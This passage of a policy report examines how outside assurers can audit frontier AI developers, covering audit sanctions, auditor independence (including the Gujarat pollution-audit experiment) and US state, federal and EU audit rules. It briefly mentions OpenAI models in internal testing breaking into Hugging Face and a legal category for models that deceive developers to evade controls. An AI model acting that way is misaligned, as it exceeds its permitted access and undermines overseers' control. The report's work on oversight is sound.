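A commitment is easiest to write into the contract between the assurer and the developer, but it may be hard to enforce. An assurer is unlikely to sue its client over a late software change. Realistically, it can stop work and say publicly why, so the contract should protect its right to do both. Customers have more power, because they can withhold a renewal until the developer closes a finding. Brundage and colleagues want governments to use their purchasing power too, by requiring audits of the frontier AI they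 buy.

False statements to a government customer can also have legal consequences. The US Department of Justice has pursued defence contractors under the False Claims Act for allegedly failing to meet cybersecurity requirements in their contracts. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that contractors still face this risk when they submit inaccurate self-assessments. An AI developer that falsely told a federal customer it had completed a required repair might face a similar claim. That risk would discourage the developer from lying about the repair but would not by itself make it carry out the repair.

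The board can do more from inside the company, because it can replace the chief executive or refuse to approve a launch. Brundage and colleagues want boards to receive full, unredacted audit reports. Gomez and colleagues suggest that internal auditors, who report to the board, could also examine release gates, escalation routes and powers to override controls. The assurer or the internal auditors need to tell the board when fixes are overdue, since the executives responsible for the delay have a reason to play it down. Even then, a board may care as much about the launch date as the executives do. Gomez and colleagues also note that it is difficult to keep auditors independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

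Publication costs little and, once the contract allows it, needs nobody's permission. The assurer could publish the number of open findings at each grade, how long each has been open, and how many it has had to reopen, without revealing the weaknesses themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker, run by an oversight body, that would show each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. It would be a natural place to list overdue findings. But embarrassment is a limited sanction, and public safety grades did not prevent four leading developers from weakening or dropping their promises to pause dangerous development.

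Suspending a certificate puts more pressure on a developer, but only if the developer needs the certificate. A defence contractor without the required CMMC status loses access to new contracts. A frontier developer might lose very little if its voluntary safety certificate were suspended, unless large customers or governments had begun to insist on one.

Insurers could charge a developer more for as long as a finding stays open. The American nuclear industry's own insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a poor grade costs a plant money even though the public never sees it. But an insurer has a reason to charge more only if its policy covers the harm that the open finding might cause. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on these requests quickly.

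A regulator can impose the strongest penalty, ordering a company to stop, as the Peach Bottom case shows. But a regulator may take years to acquire that power, and a government can withdraw a requirement shortly before it takes effect, as happened with CMMC. An assurer should therefore have other sanctions in the meantime.

For the early-release finding, the contract could set these out in order. If the lock were not working by 31 August, the assurer would tell the chief executive on 7 September and the board on 30 September. At the end of October, it would suspend its conclusion about release decisions and notify the customers who relied on it. At the end of November, it would publish the overdue finding. The developer could stop the process at any point by passing the test, but it could not extend the deadlines itself.

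## Keeping an assurer independent over many years

An assurer has to work closely with a developer to help it improve. Engineers must trust the assurer enough to admit what doesn't work, and the assurer needs time to learn which explanations to believe. But it also has to keep enough distance to judge the developer. Contractual sanctions have little effect unless the assurer is willing to suspend a conclusion in the week of an important launch, which may be harder in the sixth year than in the first.

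### How a long relationship can bias judgement

An auditor that charges $500,000 for one engagement and does not expect to return loses no future income from that client by writing a harsh report. An assurer that earns $2 million a year and hopes to stay for eight more years has $16 million at stake. Brundage and colleagues want to forbid payment that depends on an audit's result, but they do not think this is enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work depends on the result.

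Fear of losing access can have a similar effect on an evaluator funded by donations. If a developer stops sharing its unreleased models, the evaluator loses the subject of its research. The developer does not need to make threats, since everyone involved knows that its participation is voluntary.

Familiarity can bias evaluators even when they have nothing to gain. After getting to know a developer's staff over three years, an evaluator may accept an explanation from them that would have been unconvincing from a stranger. An evaluator who has read 20 monthly release logs without finding a problem may also skim the next one.

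Giving advice also makes it harder for an assurer to stay independent. Suppose the assurer had designed the software lock meant to stop early releases in the last section's example. If the lock failed, the assurer would have to report its own mistake.

Finally, evaluators may have worked for the developer or may hope to work there one day. Brundage and colleagues say that many experts on frontier AI also own shares in the companies, and they worry that excluding all of these experts would leave too few qualified auditors.

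### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to protect auditors from these pressures comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator.

Audit teams needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees.

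Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities, and chose about half at random for the new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
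- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks", repeating a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy as measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

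Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of the particle readings just below the limit, where they showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

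The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. At least part of the drop came from firms changing how they reported, rather than from the system attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that paid them.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues had reason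 to think those readings were genuine, since the same plants had records of violations.

The regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no choice, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL, the research network the four researchers belong to, reports the fall in air and water pollutants as 28 per cent, although the original paper found no significant change in air pollution alone.

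Gujarat's old system already had qualified auditors, a three-year limit and severe penalties on paper, but the plants chose and paid the auditors, who still invented results. An AI developer that promised only to change its assurer every three years would be relying on a rule that didn't prevent false reporting in Gujarat.

The experiment leaves some important questions open. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure what each contributed, though a jump in reported pollution when the accuracy bonus began is indirect evidence that the bonus helped. They assigned auditors afresh each year and followed them for only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Back-checks also work best when two people can measure the same thing, so they suit tests of a model, which an assurer can repeat fairly easily, better than judgements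 about safety culture.

### Whether financial audits get worse with time

Accounting researchers have studied long relationships much more directly, and they disagree about whether these do any harm.

Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Audit Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, measured how long errors in companies' accounts lasted. Errors lasted about 9.4 per cent less time under newer auditors than under auditors with medium tenure, and 6.4 per cent longer under long-standing ones. An error that lasted two years under a medium-tenure auditor would have lasted about two months less under a newer one and about a month and a half more under a long-standing one.

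Singer and Zhang also studied companies that had to find new auditors, whether their accounts were good or bad, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. Errors that had begun under Andersen ended significantly sooner than similar errors at companies that kept their auditor. This is good evidence that a fresh look helps end errors sooner, though the new auditors may have been unusually suspicious of anything Andersen had approved. The study covers only errors that eventually came to light, so it cannot show whether long-standing auditors allow more of them to happen.

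Other results favour longer relationships. Bell, Causholli and Knechel examined one international firm's internal reviews of 265 American audits, as summarised in the International Federation of Accountants' *Impacts of Audit Firm Tenure and Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services*. First-year audits were the weakest, but most of them were of former Andersen clients, and the weakness disappeared when those were excluded. For listed companies, quality rose slowly and was best after more than 13 years, while for private companies it rose quickly and then declined when the relationship became very long.

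Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, estimated a mathematical model of the audit market in which experience with a client makes good audits cheaper. In their simulation, compulsory rotation of audit firms increased misstatements, because the firms put less into relationships they knew would end and newly hired firms did worse work.

A third group of results shows that long tenure has little effect on audit quality either way. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data on more than 3,300 clients of six large American audit firms. In the United States, the partner who leads an audit must hand over after five years. On average, they found no decline in quality over those years and little benefit from the new partner. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, argue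 that many earlier studies compared different kinds of client, because companies that keep an auditor for a long time already differ at the start from those that do not. When they followed the same pairs of client and auditor over time, they found no evidence that quality changed.

Factory inspections suggest that auditors may report fewer violations as they become familiar with a client, but more as they gain general experience. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before, and when the audit team was less experienced or less trained. They also reported fewer when the supplier was paying. This fits the Gujarat results, although these auditors were not assigned at random.

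On this evidence, a long relationship does not reliably harm an audit, and a short limit is hard to justify by itself. But auditors of companies listed in America also face lawsuits, government-backed inspection and the five-year rule for partners. Gipper and colleagues suggest that these constraints may explain why they found no decline. AI assurers face very few of them, so long relationships could easily do more damage in their field.

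### Safeguards and the biases they address

| Safeguard | Bias it mainly addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating people | Familiarity | Their firm still wants the contract |
| Rotating firms | Familiarity, hopes of endless renewal | The firm may hope to be invited back |
| Cooling-off periods | Hopes of employment | Fees and friendships |
| Payment through a pool | Dependence on fees | Fear of losing access |
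| Assignment by a third body | Dependence on fees, fear of losing access | Familiarity |
| Separate advisory and judging teams | Reviewing one's own advice | One firm profits from both |
| Checks by a second auditor | Any bias that changes the result | The second auditor may share the bias |
| Supervision of auditors | Any bias that shows in the records | Supervisors may be slow or too few |

A 2014 European Union reform requires listed companies and similar bodies to change audit firms after ten years. The American audit regulator wanted a similar rule, but Congress blocked it in 2013, so in the United States only the people doing the audit rotate. Rotating people is cheaper than changing firms and keeps the firm's files in use. But the firm still has an interest in keeping the client, and a new lead evaluator may hear from a manager how valuable that client is.

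Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and audit organisations, in either direction. Because experts are scarce, they would still let a developer's recent employee do narrow technical work on an audit led by someone else. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

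Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An assurer whose clients all paid equally would need ten clients to meet the 10 per cent limit, or seven to meet the 15 per cent limit. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, but raising it would not make the assurer any less dependent on its clients. The assurer could reduce that dependence by taking on other kinds of client.

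They list other sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk industries, and a levy on the whole AI industry. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but recommend no single model because there is so little evidence. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Several of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, whose income these choices would affect. A levy seems the most promising option for frontier developers, since the sums are small compared with their other costs.

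A pool would achieve little if developers could still choose whichever assurer seemed most lenient. Duflo and colleagues make this point about Gujarat, where fixed pay without random assignment would have let plants choose a lenient auditor. For frontier AI, an outside body could draw an assurer from a short list of qualified candidates without conflicts of interest. Drawing a new one every year would waste what each assurer had learned, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where a client takes a long time to understand.

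Since 2019, South Korea has required a listed company that has chosen its own auditors for six years to accept the regulator's choice for the next three. Accounting researchers Kim and Kim found that the rule was associated with better financial reporting, measured mainly by how much companies smooth their profits from year to year. A study of the rule's first three years, *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, found that audit quality fell on average but rose where the previous auditor had stayed for six years or more.

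The Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reported that research commissioned by the Korean government found no clear improvement from the rule and two related reforms. Average audit fees more than doubled, from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won in 2021, according to the newspaper's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views*, although the related reforms probably contributed. The Korean results suggest that assigning a new auditor helps most when it ends a very long relationship and may do harm when it ends a short one.

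**Separate teams.** Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between assurance and consulting. The accounting evidence on this is also mixed. Among the audits Bell and colleagues studied, listed companies that also bought other services from their auditor were 7 percentage points more likely to get a high-quality audit, but private companies that did so were 18 points less likely. Most frontier developers have been private companies, whose auditors face less outside scrutiny, so the second figure is more worrying. Using two teams within one firm would keep staff from assessing their own work, but the firm's partners would still profit from both services. Getting advice from a separate firm would be safer.

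**Second-auditor checks.** Suppose a second assurer re-examines a random fifth of the first one's conclusions, the same proportion as in Gujarat. If the first assurer had softened five conclusions, the second would have a 67 per cent chance of checking at least one of them. The developer should not choose the second assurer or know in advance which conclusions it will check.

**Supervision.** After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that could set standards, certify auditors and revoke credentials. They also want standard contract terms and public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial interests. California is creating a register of AI auditors.

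None of the private arrangements fully removes an assurer's fear of losing access, because a developer that takes part voluntarily can always stop. A contract could reduce that fear by guaranteeing access for a fixed term, allowing dismissal only for stated reasons and letting the assurer publish its own account if the developer ends the relationship early. Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR's team publishes, which protects the team's reports but does not guarantee that it will keep its access.

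### Who counts as independent

On 6 November 2026 Desai, the head of the audit firm Schellman, criticised the White House accord of 29 September, in which AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise even if their assessments differed greatly in quality. One might, for example, hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was reviewing.

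Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods and independent review of assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. The criticism is still sound, because a promise of independent assessment means little if each developer can define "independent" for itself.

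The remedies are not equally strong. Gujarat's auditors were qualified and certified but still unreliable. Independent review of completed work is closer to the back-checks that formed part of the successful reform. Desai's list also leaves the developer free to choose and pay its assessor, the arrangement that Duflo and colleagues blame for much of the false reporting.

### Changing the judge and keeping the knowledge

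Rotation loses much of the knowledge that a standing relationship is meant to build. A new assurer has to learn which logs are complete, which teams keep informal records and why an earlier repair was done the way it was. Gipper and colleagues found that audit hours jump in a new partner's first year. Large clients avoid some of the disruption because the incoming partner appears to "shadow" the outgoing one before taking over.

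An assurer could similarly stagger its staff's terms. In a team of six with three-year terms, two would leave each year. Nobody would stay long enough to grow too close to the developer, and four of the six would always have at least a year's experience of it. But newcomers may absorb the old team's assumptions. Gipper and colleagues found more disruption when several senior people changed together, but also more corrections to past accounts, which suggests that a wholly new team notices things a staggered one might miss.

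A more thorough design would separate those who gather evidence from those who judge it. A permanent technical team would run the monitoring, investigate incidents and get to know the engineers. A different organisation, appointed for perhaps four years by someone other than the developer, would set the grades and sign the conclusions. The permanent team could then be friendly with the engineers with less risk of biasing the verdict. The judging organisation would need the right to choose its own samples and interview staff privately, or it would see only what the permanent team chose to show it.

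An assurer's records have to remain usable after the people who made them leave. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning well enough for another auditor to reproduce the approach and verify the results. A successor would also need the open findings with their original deadlines, and a note of anything the previous assurer suspected but could not establish. An oversight body or another neutral party should hold the archive, since the developer and the outgoing assurer might both be tempted to remove material that reflects badly on them. The developer has to agree in the first contract that the records can pass to a successor, because confidentiality terms could otherwise prevent this years later.

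Double grading is also useful at a handover. If the new assurer gives lower grades than the outgoing one in five areas out of six, the outgoing assurer might have grown lenient, or the new one might have misunderstood the company. A third assurer could regrade the disputed areas without knowing who gave which grade, and the report should print all three sets of grades.

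## What laws and voluntary commitments require

By December 2026, Illinois had passed the first American law to require yearly audits of frontier developers. In Europe, companies that had signed a code of practice had agreed to let outsiders test their riskiest models. Six companies had also promised the White House they would hire auditors. None of these measures uses maturity levels or requires full continuous assurance, although the European code has elements of continuous assurance.

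The table compares them with an older New York City law on hiring tools, which has been in force long enough to show how companies respond to a mandatory annual audit.

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice | New York City Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six companies that signed | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Employers that use certain hiring tools |
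| How often | Not stated | Every year | For each new model, with exceptions | Every year |
| Access | Not stated | The law gives auditors access | Outside evaluators can test versions with few safeguards | Data on whom the tool selects |
| Who may assess | An independent "auditor or evaluator" | An independent third party | Qualified independent evaluators | An auditor with no stake in the tool or employer |
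| Who sees the findings | A committee of the board | The public, in redacted form | The EU's AI Office | The public, in summary |
| After a breach | No penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Fines under the EU's AI Act | $500 to $1,500 per violation |
| Result | At least one audit | Repeated audit | Repeated evaluation, with some continuing duties | Repeated audit |

### The White House accord

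On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks. It will run controls on what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. An internal team will make sure that the controls work. An outsider will assess the same thing independently, and an independent committee of the board will receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

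This design is better than testing the finished model shortly before release, because it covers training, when some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened, and gives the findings to people who can overrule the chief executive. The outsider has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), as accountants do for a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

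But the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If its control is a weekly check of a few agent logs, an auditor could truthfully report that the check happens every week and is operating as intended, even if it would miss most break-ins. The four commitments also don't specify how often the auditor returns, what the auditor may see or whether the public learns the result. They don't define independence either, an omission Desai complained about.

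The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
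| Publish a dated plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

As Stan points out, there is no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet every deadline with an auditor who has signed a contract but examined nothing.

The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditor arrives up to a month before the company must have standards to audit against. This could be useful if the auditor reads the drafts and points out any standards that are too vague to check. But if the auditor helps write them, it will later judge its own work. The board committee is supposed to review compliance with the accord by 31 January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external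 auditor*. By then the committee will probably have plans and appointments to review, but few audit results.

Nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. A company that openly missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment, but one that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor might break existing laws against deceptive business practices.

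The accord may change little at some of the companies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic let in a METR team within weeks of signing and could probably meet the December deadline with assessors it already has. The accord could matter more at xAI, which received an F in the latest AI Safety Index and was not part of METR's pilot in early 2026.

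The accord leaves each contract to set how much access auditors get, and what they achieve will depend on that access. Duball cites a New York Times report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face and that the company ignored them. An auditor who read only the written controls would probably have missed those warnings, but one who could interview staff and read their messages might have taken them to the board.

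In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme, separate from the accord, for developers of the most capable models. The administration reportedly finished that framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it is more or less demanding than the accord.

### Illinois: a yearly audit against the company's own plan

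Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, as the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The state's House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty begins later, on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The first reports under the Act may therefore appear more than a year after the accord's auditors start work.

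The audit duty applies only to developers that use an exceptionally large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* adds that the law applies even if only part of the developer's activity takes place in Illinois. The leading American developers are probably all covered, but a small laboratory with a very dangerous model might not be.

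The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own "frontier AI framework", which the Illinois General Assembly defines as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The developer must publish the framework and update it every year.

Auditing developers against their own frameworks spares legislators from writing technical tests that would soon be out of date, but it also lets developers set the standard. Suppose one company promises to test every new model for at least three weeks, and another promises "appropriate" testing. The first fails its audit if it stops after 18 days, while the second could stop after four days and argue that this was appropriate. Developers may therefore make their frameworks vaguer, although competitors, journalists and customers can compare each new version with the last.

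Auditors could also disagree about what counts as "substantial" compliance. In the earlier example, the invented developer released 2 of 11 models before its safety committee had finished. One auditor might consider nine correct releases substantial compliance, and another might say that a rule against early releases has failed if a company breaks it twice in a year.

A yearly audit is frequent enough to check whether a company follows its procedures, as long as the auditor samples decisions from the whole year. The Act requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model, so the auditor can use these reports as a list of releases to sample from.

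The list will omit models that only the developer's own staff use, because the Illinois General Assembly defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. OpenAI's models were still in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face. An auditor who wants to find similar cases will have to ask for the company's internal records.

The auditor also cannot treat officially reported incidents as a complete list of failures. The theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" under the Act's first heading only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control of a model. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody could fall outside all these definitions and still reveal a serious weakness.

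Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says developers must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The reports should help outsiders compare companies, though imperfectly, because each company has a different framework.

The state's attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Members of the public cannot sue under the Act. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels costs about the same amount, so a developer that cared only about money might save little by complying. Most large companies would still commission an audit to avoid having an attorney general announce that they had refused one.

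### California and Virginia: who may be an auditor

The main frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require audits. California does require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose in their transparency reports how much outside evaluators were involved, though a company can comply by disclosing that it used very few.

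Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two newer California laws about assessors, both enacted in 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will bring together working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the law's name for assurers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, which would be 2027 for these two, but the standards will take longer to write.

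A register would let customers check that an auditor is genuine and let the state remove bad ones. However, registration is weak evidence of honesty, since the unreliable auditors in Gujarat were certified. Many assessors in this field call themselves evaluators, so if the state interprets "audit" narrowly, a firm might get around the ban on unregistered auditors by selling the same work as an evaluation. A broad interpretation could keep small specialist groups out until they complete the paperwork, and assessors are already scarce.

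Virginia is at an earlier stage. Under HB 797, a state legislative commission will study how to license independent AI auditors and then recommend a law. HB 797 itself requires nothing of developers or auditors. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027 if the study stays on schedule.

Illinois has required audits before settling in detail who is qualified to do them, while California is deciding who is qualified first. An Illinois developer could sensibly choose an auditor from California's register, but this would work well only if the two states agreed on what makes an auditor qualified.

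### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a very large scale. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

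A signatory must test such a model itself and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. Independent testing is not required if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one the company has already assessed, or if the company searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. For the search, the code suggests a public call for applications that stays open for 20 business days. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, will need to check that companies really searched.

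After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators can read the models' written reasoning too, where it is available. This is roughly the access that Brundage and colleagues expect at their lowest assurance level.

The company sends the AI Office a report on each model, which includes any outside evaluators' reports. It must revise the report if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Like continuous assurance, these duties combine scheduled updates with updates triggered by changes. The main difference is that the developer decides whether a change requires an update, and there is no standing assurer to dispute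 that decision.

The code calls for much less outside scrutiny of the company than of its models. Signatories should have an internal audit function or something equivalent, with external assurance only where appropriate. Outsiders could therefore test a developer's models thoroughly without learning how it decides what to release. The Illinois audit, by contrast, checks whether the company follows its plan and does not necessarily include new tests of the model. A developer subject to both would be examined more completely than under either one alone.

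The European penalties are far larger. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times the higher Illinois figure. But the public may see little of the evidence behind a decision, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

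### What happened when New York City required annual audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers may use certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

For each group, the auditor divides the share of candidates the tool selects by the share for the most successful group. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although the figures might help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. That risk gives employers a reason to conclude that the law does not apply to them.

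In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, might use no such software, or might have decided that its managers have enough say over the final choice. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

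The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the department responsible for the law had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Of the test calls the comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline, 75 per cent did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

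Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems because revenue and computing power are much easier to establish than whether a manager relied on a piece of software, and frontier developers are few and well known. They also have to file disclosure statements with the state, so the attorney general should know whose audit to expect. New York's experience with complaints is a more useful warning, because a job applicant rarely knows how software ranked them, and a member of the public is even less likely to know that a developer skipped a safety test. The attorney general will need staff who can read and question the audits without waiting for a complaint.

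### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. The VET AI Act would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside assurance. A bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act followed in June 2026, the same week that OpenAI proposed its own federal framework (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

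Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that agreement was "elusive" and that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Trump opposes federal legislation, although the accord he signed says that turning its steps into law over time may make sense.

A federal law would not necessarily strengthen the audits. Congress has considered blocking state AI laws. If it did so and enacted the accord in its present form, developers nationwide would have to hire an auditor, but they might lose the Illinois duties to have an audit every year and publish the results.

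### The argument over compulsory audits

Critics of the accord doubt that companies will police themselves when doing so is expensive. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants "robust legal liability" and regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences of incidents like the recent break-ins will grow as models improve.

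Others prefer voluntary commitments. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

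The companies have mostly welcomed the accord. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more cautious, saying that ways to address AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. Unlike the voluntary accord, the Illinois audit requirement is a legal duty, and Freeman Mathis & Gary report that it was contentious among some industry groups.

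Trump himself objected on practical grounds, telling reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Auditing them is hard, but METR's short engagements at OpenAI and Anthropic still produced useful findings, so complexity is a better reason to give auditors time and access than to exclude them.

The shortage of assessors is a stronger objection. If every large developer needs an audit in the same months of 2028, some may get a hurried one from people who have never examined a frontier model. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, warns that audit firms that work properly need protection from being undercut by firms that don't. Auditors have an interest in such protection, but the old system in Gujarat did produce cheap and worthless audits. The delay until 2028 gives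 Illinois some time to prevent this.

A legal duty has a clear advantage over a voluntary promise because the developer cannot opt out of audits altogether. In Illinois, a developer will be able to replace an auditor it dislikes but will still need another one the following year. This reduces the developer's power over auditors but doesn't remove it, because the developer commissions the audit and can look for someone more lenient. McDermott notes that the Act includes rules on auditors' independence and pay. Having the state assign auditors, which was the central part of the Gujarat reform, would reduce that power further.

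### Buyers and insurers

Customers can require audits even if no law does. A bank, for example, could refuse to renew a developer's contract without a recent audit of the model the bank uses. Governments can do this on a larger scale, as the US defence department did with CMMC. But the suspension of that programme's second phase shows that purchasing rules can be as easy to halt as other rules.

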